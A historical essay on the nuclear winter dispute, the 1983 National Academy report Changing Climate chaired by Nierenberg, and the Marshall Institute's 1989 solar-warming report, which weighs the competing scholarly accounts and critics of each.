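The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could examine the work. Sagan sent a draft to fifty scientists, and about a hundred discussed the work at a closed meeting in April 1983. On 30 October he described it in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with more than ten million readers. A public conference opened in Washington the next day, almost eight weeks before the paper came out. George Rathjens, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, protested that scientists "don't publish first results in Parade magazine". The historian Jill Lepore points out in The New Yorker's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017) that the critics did not know Science had already reviewed and accepted the paper.

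Sagan's certainty did more damage than his timing. According to Lepore, the Parade article used only the worst-case numbers and presented nuclear winter as the consensus of more than a hundred scientists. In Foreign Affairs he wrote that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence". In the same article, published a year before the National Academy of Sciences released its study, he reported that an academy panel had come to similar conclusions. Sagan also raised the possibility of human extinction. Turco later said he had never believed that nuclear winter alone could cause it.

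Sagan also based a policy proposal on the calculations. He argued that if 100 megatons might be enough for a catastrophe, the superpowers had to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size. A first strike would be suicidal even without retaliation. "The attacked nation need not lift a finger", he said in a lecture quoted by The Harvard Crimson. His most demanding proposal thus relied on his group's most extreme case, and opponents of arms cuts had good reason to scrutinise it. Edward Teller told him privately that he was "an excellent propagandist", but Teller's scientific objection was that the uncertainties were too large to be sure of a nuclear winter. Oreskes and Conway note that Teller accepted it might be severe enough to cause widespread crop failure, and that his remedy was to store more food.

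### A smaller number

In 1984 the climate scientists Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, filled some of the gaps in the model by using a three-dimensional one in which the air could move. According to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, another summary of the book, they got a cooling of 10 to 20 degrees instead of 35. In its study, published that December, the academy stressed the uncertainties but warned of "temperature changes of a size that could have devastating consequences".

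In the summer of 1986, Thompson and Schneider presented the revision in Foreign Affairs, where Sagan had also published. They wrote that science could now relegate the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis to "a vanishingly low level of probability". Earlier that year Schneider had told a meeting that after a severe war of 6,500 megatons, July temperatures in the middle of the United States might be somewhat above 10 °C. He later called this "nuclear fall, not winter", though it would still be far too cold for a normal harvest. He and Thompson accepted that smoke would block sunlight and chill the ground, but disputed how large these effects would be.

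The TTAPS team conceded much of the point in a second paper in Science in January 1990. They now expected a full-scale war in midsummer to cool land under the smoke by an average of 10 to 20 degrees, and the interiors of continents by 20 to 40. The New York Times's *Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back* (1990) reported this as a retreat from an original forecast of 15 to 25 degrees of cooling. The original forecast was a fall of 35 degrees, and the newspaper seems to have mistaken the 1983 paper's below-zero temperatures for the size of the fall. The retreat in the average was therefore larger than the newspaper reported. For continental interiors, which the ocean-free model resembled most, 35 degrees was still within the new range.

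Schneider said the two groups' numbers had "more or less converged". The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much material would burn. Turco's group assumed about five billion tonnes. Richard Small, who had worked from the blueprints of real buildings, thought the United States could contribute at most 1.5 billion tonnes, and Europe and the Soviet Union proportionately less. Rathjens put Small's latest smoke estimates into a standard model and got a cooling of about 9 degrees.

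### Russell Seitz's attack

Russell Seitz, who attacked the American Physical Society's study in 1987, was a cousin of the institute's chairman. His article on nuclear winter appeared in the autumn 1986 issue of *The National Interest*, a conservative foreign-policy quarterly, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed a shorter version. He cited Thompson and Schneider's revision but wrote mainly about the scientists' conduct and motives. In a text based on the article, reproduced on his web page *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, he pronounced the theory dead from a "notorious lack of scientific integrity". He adapted the phrase from a letter to *Nature* by Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist.

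Several of his complaints were fair. The supporting data ran to 136 pages, and the Science paper cited them only as "in preparation". By his account, the organisers had paid a public relations firm an $80,000 retainer before the April meeting began. He also collected damaging remarks from eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman's "I really don't think these guys know what they're talking about."

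Seitz's reasoning about the climate was much weaker. He likened the model's assumptions to forty coin tosses that all had to come up heads, and put the odds close to those of being dealt a royal flush. The comparison fails mainly because a wrong guess about the smoke only makes the cooling larger or smaller, whereas one tail ruins a run of heads. His odds were also wrong, since forty heads in a row is more than a million times less likely than a royal flush. The TTAPS group had already run several dozen scenarios to cover the range of uncertainty. Seitz also wrote that the worst case now meant temperatures warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach, but Palm Beach averages about 19 °C in January, well above what Schneider expected for the Midwest in July.

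Seitz was able to do this because Sagan, whom millions of television viewers trusted, had presented the worst case as the finding. Once other scientists had shown that the worst case was very unlikely, a critic could claim that the whole hypothesis was wrong, and few readers would notice that the corrected estimates were still for a cooling of 10 degrees or more. Covey defended the TTAPS scientists' integrity against Emanuel, but he agreed that Sagan had been wrong to go public early and thought the group should have made it clearer that the figure of 35 degrees was out of date.

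### Did the institute commission it?

Jastrow was clearly hostile to the nuclear winter theory. Oreskes and Conway quote him as calling the climate effects "minor to negligible" and writing that the scenario could not have served Soviet leaders better "if it had been designed for that purpose". In a 1986 fund-raising letter, according to Shortform, he argued that the shrinking forecasts showed the TTAPS scientists had exaggerated by ignoring mitigating factors.

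The suspicion about Moscow had some basis. The CIA wrote a secret assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, which examined how far Soviet leaders were exploiting the subject for propaganda. But the claim could be true even if it was useful to Moscow, and it could also embarrass the Soviet authorities. Lepore reports that when they arrested the physician Vladimir Brodsky in 1985, they charged him with, among other things, passing on a letter that asked the Soviet Academy of Sciences to give nuclear winter more publicity.

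The evidence that the institute was behind Russell Seitz's article is weaker. Oreskes and Conway write that Jastrow suggested privately that the scientists were acting fraudulently and "then hired a spokesman to push the claim in public". Shortform identifies the spokesman as Russell Seitz. Another web page, *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, says the institute paid for part of the article. Neither page offers a contract, payment record or letter as evidence. LitCharts, summarising the same chapter, mentions only that the two Seitzes were cousins. In her 2015 paper, Oreskes wrote that the founders began to challenge the evidence on nuclear winter in the mid-1980s, but she did not mention Russell Seitz.

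In his own account, Seitz lists one affiliation, as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, and never mentions the institute. This is weak evidence either way, since a writer with a sponsor might well leave the sponsor out. Jastrow did attack nuclear winter and use the dispute to raise money, and Seitz, his chairman's cousin, published a similar attack in the same year. The claim that Jastrow hired Seitz is plausible but rests on Oreskes and Conway's word. Seitz could have reached his view without being paid to, and he says he interviewed people who had attended the April meeting. He did not become a reliable ally of the institute on climate either, since on the same web page he criticises "energy industry flacks" for denying that carbon dioxide has a warming effect.

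Jastrow's immediate reason for founding the institute was the UCS's work on missile defence, but some accounts give nuclear winter a larger part in the institute's history than this suggests. In a passage quoted by Eliason, Oreskes and Conway present the institute as the SDI lobby's answer to Sagan, and Lepore traces the institutions that later disputed global warming to the campaign against nuclear winter. Sagan was prominent in the debates over both nuclear winter and missile defence, so Jastrow may not have seen much need to separate them.

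### What scientists know now

Interest in the subject faded after the Cold War. University scientists revived it beginning in 2007, at first by modelling smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that some of them have calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, even with today's smaller arsenals. Scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories have disputed how severe the effects would be.

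At Congress's request, a National Academies committee published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It observed that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and proposed that future studies consider four wars, using 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. In Ross's reading, existing research largely agrees that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. Studies conflict on whether that much soot would get there.

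Much of the uncertainty therefore lies in the fires, near the start of the process. The committee found that researchers have poor data on how much burnable material modern cities contain and do not understand well how rubble burns. They also do not know how much of the smoke would wash out in rain, or how much would be black soot, which absorbs the most sunlight. Intense fires can push smoke as high as the lower stratosphere, but not all large fires do. In 1991 Sagan predicted that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells would disrupt the Asian monsoon, but it did not. Each later step, from cooling to failed harvests to famine, adds more uncertainty. The committee expected severe environmental damage, so its review does not support Jastrow's "minor to negligible" as a general verdict, but it leaves open how cold the world would become.

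Ross thinks the scientists' employers explain much of the disagreement, since the weapons laboratories stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear posture. The agency that runs those laboratories paid for the academies' study, yet the committee did not take the laboratories' side. In the 1980s, scientists often did not hold the views their employers would suggest. Schneider, Emanuel and Rathjens worked for universities or civilian research centres, and all three criticised Sagan's version of nuclear winter. Lepore cites declassified documents showing that Navy scientists found the TTAPS paper convincing.

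The committee recommended that research groups simulate the same war scenarios with their own models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

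## Did Nierenberg's 1983 academy report play down global warming?

In October 1983, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by William Nierenberg published *Changing Climate*, a report of nearly 500 pages, through the National Research Council, the academy's operating arm. The report was a *scientific assessment*, in which an appointed panel judges what the research on a question supports. The committee expected carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to warm the Earth, but it advised more research rather than an early change in energy policy.

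Nierenberg helped to found the Marshall Institute in 1984, the year after the report. Two papers in the same history journal disagree about whether he had already begun to play down global warming. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008) that he had. His son Nicolas and two co-authors, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, replied in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010), defending the report as the honest view of the whole committee. The son had an obvious interest in the answer, but he and his co-authors worked from the committee's minutes and letters, and many of their points are easy to check.

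### What scientists had advised by 1980

An academy panel under the oceanographer Roger Revelle had studied the problem in 1977. In *Overview and Recommendations*, part of its report *Energy and Climate*, the panel wrote that if further research confirmed the potential for climatic change, "it may be necessary to reverse the trend in consumption of fossil fuels".

The Jason defence panel took up the question next, and Nierenberg co-wrote its report with ten others. MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979), in *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 2 to 3 °C on average and the poles by 10 °C. In the abstract, they expected the doubling by about 2035 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4.3 per cent a year, or between 2040 and 2060 if it grew more slowly. Climate specialists thought the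 Jason model was too simple.

The lead author, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, also wrote an article for the Washington Post against President Jimmy Carter's plan to subsidise synthetic fuels made from coal and shale, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. Senator Abraham Ribicoff read the article and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The academy assigned a small group under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Charney's group had little time and considered only how well scientists could estimate the warming. It estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 4.5 °C of warming. The members looked for a neglected physical effect that would make the warming negligible and found none. They thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, and said that nobody could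 yet project the social consequences.

Congress passed Carter's programme in the Energy Security Act of June 1980, which set a target of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. To satisfy Ribicoff and others, the act also ordered the academy to study what burning this fuel would do to the atmosphere, including the "economic, physical, climatic and social effects".

### How the committee made its report

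The academy had begun to prepare before the act passed. In October 1979 Verner Suomi, the chairman of its Climate Research Board, asked Nierenberg to lead a planning panel. The board also asked Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, to head a second panel on the social side of the problem. Revelle, Nierenberg, the ecologist George Woodwell and the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky served on Schelling's panel. In the spring of 1980 the panel reported that it could not yet answer most of the policy questions, and wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

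Most of these people then joined the new committee, which Nierenberg formally took over in September 1980. The government was slow to release the money, and most of the work stopped for nearly a year while Nierenberg and the committee's executive secretary, John Perry, lobbied for the funds.

No member knew the whole subject, so the committee gave each topic to a specialist, who signed the resulting chapter. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, wrote the forecast of carbon dioxide emissions with Gary Yohe. Revelle covered sea level, Smagorinsky covered climate models, and a group under Gunter Weller looked for signs of warming in the temperature record. Schelling alone wrote the chapter on policy and the consequences for society. Jesse Ausubel, who worked for the committee, drafted a ninety-page synthesis. Nierenberg edited it, and the members met for two days in March 1983 to review it.

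Nordhaus departed furthest from earlier forecasts, which had mostly extended the recent growth in fuel use indefinitely. He chose a low, a medium and a high value for each of many uncertain quantities, such as population growth, economic growth and how easily other energy sources could replace fossil fuels. He ran his model with different combinations of these values to work out how probable each level of carbon dioxide was. In the National Academy of Sciences report, he and Yohe argued that a single best guess gives policymakers too little information, while a list of possible futures without probabilities leads to "endless arguments" about which to take seriously. In their average case, carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million, roughly double its old level, around 2070. At the usual growth rate of 4.3 per cent, it would have done so by 2035.

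This result gave the world about 35 more years, and several other chapters were also less alarming than earlier work. But the committee did not treat the problem as trivial. The members wrote in the executive summary that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." They suggested that governments might find it easier to begin with greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

### The charge against the chairman

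Oreskes, Conway and Shindell wrote that a consensus for limiting carbon dioxide was emerging among scientists in 1980. They did not accuse Nierenberg of denying that the Earth would warm, but said he rejected this consensus because he believed that people could adapt to whatever happened, and therefore relied on the two economists. The natural scientists on his committee had described a physical danger, while Schelling had treated the changes as lying "beyond the lifetimes of contemporary decision-makers". They argued that the synthesis adopted Schelling's view and gave the most hopeful reading wherever the evidence was uncertain.

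This would explain why *Changing Climate* expressed deep concern but, oddly, proposed little except further study. But the charge is both that scientists already agreed on the need for action and that Nierenberg overrode his own committee.

### Was there a consensus for action?

The Jason report is poor evidence for such a consensus, because it says that, given the uncertainties, "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions" to limit the effects of carbon dioxide. MacDonald's campaign against synthetic fuels is consistent with this, since a government can decline to subsidise a dirtier fuel without taking far-reaching action on fuels already in use.

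Charney's group gave no policy advice, but Suomi warned in his foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". His reason was that the oceans delay warming. If the warming lags decades behind the rise in carbon dioxide, a good deal more will already be in store by the time anyone can measure it. Even if scientists learned faster than the climate changed, as Schelling's panel expected, they could still learn too late to prevent that warming. Neither the Jason report nor Charney's resolved this disagreement.

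Revelle's 1977 panel gives Oreskes and her co-authors better support. It said that it "may be necessary" for the country to burn less fossil fuel if later research confirmed the risk, and Charney's group then partly confirmed it. Nicolas Nierenberg and his co-authors mention the 1977 report, but mainly for its forecasts and its requests for research. Still, the panel's statement falls well short of a recommendation, and Revelle sat on both Schelling's panel and Nierenberg's committee. The historian Spencer Weart, who took no part in the dispute, concluded that in this period "nobody of consequence proposed to regulate CO2 emissions". Scientists increasingly agreed that the Earth would warm, and a few, including Woodwell and MacDonald, wanted the government to act, but there was no general agreement that it should.

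### Did Nierenberg override his committee?

The 2008 paper made several mistakes about Nierenberg, the committee's chairman. Its authors suggested that the academy picked him because of his conservative politics and his role on Reagan's transition team. But the board appointed him while Carter was president, and he had been leading the work for a year when Reagan won the election. They found it striking that the committee included two economists, but Congress had asked for a study of economic and social effects. They also quoted a 1978 memo in which Nierenberg wrote that carbon dioxide was "not particularly different from others that have been dealt with". The surrounding sentences are about the difficulty of forecasting the climate, and he was not saying that society had coped with such problems before.

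The accusation about the warming estimate is more interesting. According to the synthesis, the true figure for doubled carbon dioxide probably lay in the lower half of the range from 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Oreskes and her co-authors wrote that Nierenberg had inserted this claim without evidence. In fact it follows from two of the chapters. Each doubling of carbon dioxide has about the same warming effect, so in the simplest case the warming per doubling, S, depends on the warming so far, ΔT, and on the rise in concentration from C₀ to C:

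S = ΔT / log₂(C / C₀)

The air contained about 340 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the early 1980s. That was 0.18 of a doubling if the level before industry began was 300, but 0.36 if it was only 265, in which case the same observed warming implies half the sensitivity. Weller's group used this reasoning to conclude that sensitivity might be as high as 4.5 °C if the starting level was near 300, but had to be below about 3 °C if the level was well below 300 and nothing else had affected the temperature. Leonard Machta, who wrote part of the carbon chapter, thought the starting level might have been as low as 265.

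So Nierenberg did not invent the claim, but it was only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else had affected the temperature. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C, the middle of Charney's range. The committee's preference for the lower half was reasonable in 1983 but probably a little too optimistic.

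The 2008 paper was wrong about what both Revelle and the synthesis said on sea level. It said that Revelle saw the collapse of the West Antarctic ice as an immediate threat and that the synthesis left this out. Experts at a workshop Revelle had held on the question thought it highly unlikely that the ice could disappear in less than 200 years. Revelle forecast a rise of about 70 centimetres over the next century, with faster rises possible in later centuries. The synthesis gave his figure and also warned of coastal erosion, storm surges and salt in the groundwater.

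The reply is less convincing about timing. Oreskes and her co-authors had written that the natural scientists, unlike Schelling, expected the changes within the lifetimes of living decision-makers. Nicolas Nierenberg and his co-authors said they could find no basis for this, and cited Revelle's sea-level forecasts. But sea level is among the slowest parts of the climate to respond. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025), a history published by the American Institute of Physics, reports that scientists at the end of the 1970s generally thought warming would probably become evident around 2000. Many officials of 1983 could expect to live that long.

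Their count of paragraphs in the executive summary is also weak evidence that the economists had no special weight. The first thirteen of the twenty-one numbered paragraphs are purely scientific, but the summary's advice could still have come from Schelling.

Their argument from the minutes is stronger. At a meeting in March 1982, a year before the final session on the synthesis, Machta worried that Schelling's chapter would raise awkward questions in Congress. He was relieved that it would make no recommendations, and the members agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature". Nierenberg therefore did not need to impose this view on the natural scientists at the end.

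The members did disagree about deforestation. Woodwell thought that cleared forests and soils were releasing between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while Machta and others thought this far too high. The committee settled on about two billion. A chairman who wanted to minimise the danger from fossil fuels had no reason to suppress Woodwell's estimate, because it implied that future burning would raise carbon dioxide levels by less. Scientists knew how much carbon dioxide was building up in the air each year, so if forests were adding a lot, a smaller share of total emissions must be staying in the air. Later research found that the land was absorbing more carbon than it released.

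Nierenberg wrote in his preface that all the members could "wholeheartedly" endorse the general conclusions. This is his own account, but John Perry supported it, telling Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection and that "people of this caliber are not easily cowed". Perry was recalling events 24 years later, and in the same correspondence he admitted he could hardly remember one of the most critical reviews. A note he sent Nierenberg in November 1983 is better evidence. In it he joked that they must have slipped up somewhere, because everyone liked the report and nobody was picking a fight.

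### What the reviewers thought

The academy sent a draft to sixteen outside experts and to the members of its atmospheric science board. The 2008 paper cited only one of these reviews, by Alvin Weinberg, who had spent his career in nuclear power. Weinberg complained that the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it" and asked the committee to recommend nuclear energy prominently. Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues counted two unhappy outside reviewers, Weinberg and one who thought the synthesis should have said more clearly that its findings contradicted the "generally extreme visions" of the press and Congress.

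The two critics wanted opposite changes, but both had read the chapters as reassuring. Weinberg's enthusiasm for reactors explains the remedy he proposed better than it explains his reading of the report. Most reviewers thought the draft was clear and well balanced, which suggests that its tone was not unusual among experts in 1983. The archive lacks both the exact draft they read and the committee's formal response, so neither paper can show how the synthesis changed after the reviews or who changed it.

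### The rival report from the EPA

Two days before *Changing Climate* came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its own study, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, which made more alarming forecasts. Seidel and Keyes expected warming of 2 °C by about 2040 and more than 5 °C by 2100, with sea level rising by 48 to 380 centimetres by 2100. Smagorinsky, a natural scientist on Nierenberg's committee, said publicly that the agency had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". He would have been unlikely to make that attack if the committee's natural scientists had been unhappy with a soothing synthesis in *Changing Climate*.

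The academy's and the EPA's forecasts differed less than their tone did. The EPA expected carbon dioxide to reach twice its preindustrial level by 2060, and Nordhaus's date for 600 parts per million was only ten years later. Revelle's estimate of 70 centimetres of sea-level rise was within the EPA's range, though near the bottom. The IPCC's 2021 projections for 2100 run from roughly 30 centimetres to one metre, depending on emissions, so Revelle's figure has held up well and the EPA's upper limit looks far too high.

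The two reports also gave similar advice. Seidel and Keyes calculated that a worldwide ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would lower the warming in 2100 from about 5 °C to 3.5 °C. They judged a ban politically and economically impossible, and recommended research on adapting to a warmer world. The EPA report therefore favoured adaptation even though it forecast a much larger danger than the academy's did. This weakens the inference that anyone who recommended adaptation in 1983 was playing down the science.

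Reporters nonetheless saw a contradiction. The New York Times put the EPA's warning on its front page, and its science writer Walter Sullivan summed up the academy's message as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it". According to AIP, Reagan administration officials cited the academy's report when they called the EPA's "alarmist". The academy's report lent credibility to a White House that wanted to dismiss a warning from one of its own agencies. Officials could use the report this way without misquoting it, because the committee had advised waiting.

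Their use of the report shows its political effect but not Nierenberg's purpose. Presidents of both parties had reasons to dislike alarming forecasts about coal. In April 1980 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, objected to a draft from another government body, saying that spreading concern about hazards that were still so speculative was "a serious disservice to the public".

### A break or a continuation?

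Oreskes, Conway and Shindell were right that *Changing Climate* encouraged readers to see warming as something to study and adapt to, and that this suited the administration. They did not show that Nierenberg forced that view on unwilling colleagues. The 2010 paper shows that the synthesis largely followed the chapters and that the members had agreed to leave policy alone. It does not show that waiting was wise, and it gives little attention to Suomi's warning that the evidence might arrive too late. "Played down" is a fair description of the report's tone compared with the EPA's, but not of how its synthesis treated the committee's own science.

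In his preface, Nierenberg placed carbon dioxide among the problems that have no "solution" people could agree on but are too important to ignore "until the fog lifts". His son rightly cites the passage as proof that he took the matter seriously. It also shows how little he expected from policy, years before he briefed the White House in 1989 on the institute's first climate report.

If the 2008 account were correct, the institute would only have given Nierenberg more freedom to say what he had been saying since 1980. The committee's records fit a different history, in which he held an ordinary view for a senior scientist in 1983 and kept the policy advice that went with it as the science developed. Schelling's panel had justified waiting by arguing that scientists would learn quickly. Whether Nierenberg's later position continued that argument or broke with it therefore depends on how he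 treated what they had learned by 1989.

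## What did the 1989 report say about the sun, and did it hold up?

The institute's first climate report, *Scientific Perspectives on the Greenhouse Problem*, came out in late 1989 under the names of Nierenberg, Jastrow and Seitz. It attributed much of the warming of the previous hundred years to the sun and advised the government to wait for better science. The institute released it without peer review, then published it as a book in 1990. In a hostile blog post, *No No Nierenberg or the wabid wabbit attacks*, Rabett (2008) notes that the three founders wrote the book's first 61 pages.

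Henry Hengeveld of the Canadian Climate Centre summarised the report in *Controversy About Global Warming* (1990), soon after it appeared. He disagreed with the founders but pointed out that they did not call greenhouse warming a fallacy. They argued that climate models were so uncertain that the expected warming might never come. They said the rise of 0.5 °C over the past century might only be a recovery from an unusually cool nineteenth century. They also attributed cool periods in the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries to low solar activity, and thought another "little ice age" might follow in the twenty-first. They wanted $100 million for supercomputers, which they expected to provide the information for a sound decision within three to five years.

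In the report, the founders also expected the greenhouse effect to warm the twenty-first century by about 1 °C, according to Fernau's *Letter to the Editor*, a critical letter to the journal *Science*.

### The argument from timing

Jastrow (1992), in *What Happened to the Greenhouse Effect?*, explained why the founders had become suspicious. Nearly all the warming had come before 1940, but two-thirds of the greenhouse gases had entered the air afterwards. "Greenhouse gases cannot produce a warming that occurred before they existed," he wrote. Magnetic activity on the sun's surface followed the temperature record so closely that he thought a coincidence unlikely.

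The idea that the sun affects climate was respectable. The American Institute of Physics' *Changing Sun, Changing Climate?* describes how decades of dubious claims about sunspots and weather had damaged the subject's reputation. The astronomer Jack Eddy revived it in 1976 by linking changes in solar activity over several centuries to major shifts in climate.

Jastrow's point about timing shows that greenhouse gases were not the only influence on temperature, which climate scientists already knew. James Hansen, whom Jastrow had first set to work on the greenhouse effect at the Goddard Institute, had considered greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the sun together in a 1981 paper in Science. The founders reprinted one of its figures, and the way they did so led to the most serious complaint about their honesty.

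In a chapter of *Merchants of Doubt* excerpted in *Climate Science 2* (2013), Oreskes and Conway write that the founders showed only the top part of Hansen's figure. The caption in the 1990 book, as Rabett quotes it, describes the calculations as simulations of the greenhouse effect. A reader who saw only this part would notice that the calculations fitted the temperature record poorly, but would not learn that Hansen's group had then included the other two causes. Oreskes and Conway add that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, circulated the cropped graph after climate scientists had objected to it, and conclude that this could not have been a simple mistake.

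The repetition counts against Cato more than against the founders. Showing only the greenhouse curve is a fair way to argue that greenhouse gases alone cannot explain the record, and Jastrow used a similar chart from Hansen that way in 1992. It is misleading in a case for the sun, because Hansen's group had found that the record reflected all three causes. Nierenberg and Jastrow both joined the 1990 exchange of letters in Science about the report. Jastrow was still making his argument about timing two years later, but that argument does not address the complaint that they left out the rest of the figure.

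### How much extra sunlight would it take?

*Radiative forcing* is a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by an outside factor, in watts per square metre. It allows a direct comparison between the sun and carbon dioxide. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface is four times as large as the disc of sunlight it intercepts, and the planet reflects about 30 per cent of that light. If the sun brightens by 0.1 per cent, the forcing is therefore:

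0.001 × 1,361 × ¼ × 0.7 ≈ 0.24 watts per square metre

Satellites had measured a change of about this size during the 1980s. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of nearly 4 watts, about sixteen times as much. *Comparison of Solar and Other Influences on Long-Term Climate* (Hansen, Lacis and Ruedy, 1990) responded to the institute's hope that a fading sun might cancel greenhouse warming, estimating that the sun would have to dim by 2 per cent to offset doubled carbon dioxide.

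If the climate amplified small changes in sunlight, as the founders could have argued, it should also respond strongly to greenhouse gases. If 0.24 watts had caused half a degree of warming, each watt would cause about 2 °C, and doubled carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 8 °C. Schneider, one of the climate scientists who had revised the nuclear winter estimates, made this objection to the institute.

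The objection would not apply to an amplifier that worked only on sunlight. Schatten and Arking (1990) mentioned one, only as a possibility, in *Climate Impact of Solar Variability*, the proceedings of a NASA conference. The sun's ultraviolet output varies a good deal, and the ozone layer absorbs it, which might magnify its effect on climate.

The other possibility was that the sun had brightened by much more than 0.1 per cent before satellites could measure it. Jastrow and Sallie Baliunas, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, examined records of surface magnetism, up to twenty years long, for 74 stars of about the sun's age and mass. Each star was at a random point in its long-term variations, so the group could stand in for centuries in the life of one star. By Jastrow's account, Baliunas combined the results with old sunspot counts and found evidence that the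 sun's brightness had changed by about 0.5 per cent in the past hundred years. Jastrow and Eric Posmentier put this change into a climate model, which reproduced the observed temperatures.

This was real research, and other astronomers gave it some support. At the same conference, G. W. Lockwood and B. A. Skiff of the Lowell Observatory reported that many sun-like stars vary more than the sun did in the 1980s. They thought the only remarkable thing about the sun's recent record was its "present restraint". However, most of their stars rotated faster than the sun, and none of the stars closest to the sun in magnetic activity varied by more than 0.5 per cent. Baliunas's figure was therefore at the upper limit of what these observations supported. Hansen and his colleagues cited ground-based measurements that limited the sun's variation over the past two centuries to about 0.3 per cent.

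| Change | Forcing (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Sun brightens by 0.1% (satellite measurements, 1980s) | 0.24 |
| Sun brightens by 0.3% (upper limit from the ground) | 0.7 |
| Sun brightens by 0.5% (Baliunas's estimate) | 1.2 |
| Greenhouse gases added between 1850 and 1990 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Carbon dioxide doubles | nearly 4 |

If Baliunas was right that 1.2 watts of extra sunlight caused the whole half-degree of warming, then at the same rate the greenhouse gases already in the air should have added another 0.8 to 1 °C. The Earth had not warmed that much, so something must have been holding the temperature down. The oceans were probably delaying some of the warming, and man-made haze was reflecting sunlight. Hansen and colleagues put the direct effect of the haze at between −0.5 and −1 watt, though they called the total very uncertain. Neither explanation is reassuring, because the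 missing warming would still arrive as the oceans caught up or the haze cleared.

Schatten and Arking also wrote in their summary that solar changes of about 0.5 per cent would be enough to explain the warm and cold spells of the past thousand years. If scientists could confirm that the sun had caused these spells, this would support the models that predicted a larger warming from carbon dioxide.

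### Mistakes in the solar record

The most damaging reply came from Minze Stuiver, a specialist in carbon-14, the evidence the founders had used. Carbon-14 is a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. An active sun keeps more of the rays away, so the carbon-14 in old tree rings records past solar activity. It takes time to reach the trees, so scientists shift the tree-ring dates by about fifty years. Stuiver wrote to Science in 1990 that the founders had applied this shift to figures for carbon-14 production in the air, which did not need it. With the dates corrected, he suggested "hesitantly" that the next century might bring a more active sun. He added that the link between solar activity and climate was "tenuous at best".

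Mark Fernau, of the Argonne National Laboratory, tried to reproduce the graph of sunspots that the founders had set beside the temperature record. They had averaged the sunspot numbers over 33 years without explaining why. Their curve peaked around 1945 and fell until about 1970, in step with a slight global cooling. When Fernau averaged the 33 years up to each date, the curve peaked around 1970. When he centred the average on each date instead, he found a small peak in the 1940s, but the curve then rose a little further and stayed high into the early 1970s. Either way, the sun was growing more active during much of the period when the Earth was cooling. Fernau had to guess how the founders had calculated their average, but neither of the two obvious methods produced the decline in their graph.

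Other reactions were less specific. Hengeveld reports that a scientific committee of the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions dismissed the report as poor science, and that several American researchers called it junk. Calmer critics accepted that the uncertainties were real but said they were not new, and that warming might be worse than expected as well as milder. But Richard Lindzen, a respected atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, strongly endorsed the report, and a greenhouse study by the National Academies listed it among recent challenges to the conventional view.

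In April 1990 Hansen offered a bet that at least one year from 1990 to 1992 would be warmer than any in the previous century. He hoped Jastrow would take it. By Hansen's account, Jastrow declined because he thought the sun was increasingly warming the Earth, although he had long argued that an ice age was approaching. In the surface records, 1990 was the warmest year up to then.

### The forecast and what followed

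The institute published two more forecasts in the next three years. Its second report assumed that greenhouse gases equivalent to a 50 per cent rise in carbon dioxide had caused all of the half-degree of warming. From this it calculated that a further doubling would add 1.1 °C. Jastrow called this an upper limit, since he thought the sun had caused part of the past warming. But it is an upper limit only if the oceans had already warmed fully in response to the gases and nothing was offsetting the gases' effect.

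The third report, in 1992, relied on thirteen years of satellite measurements of the atmosphere, which showed a warming of 0.06 °C per decade. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had predicted 0.3 °C per decade. Jastrow therefore divided the IPCC's estimate for the middle of the twenty-first century by five and got 0.5 °C. Hansen and his colleagues had already explained why such a short record could not support this conclusion. Even by the satellite team's optimistic estimate, the possible error was half a degree per century, as much as the whole warming under dispute.

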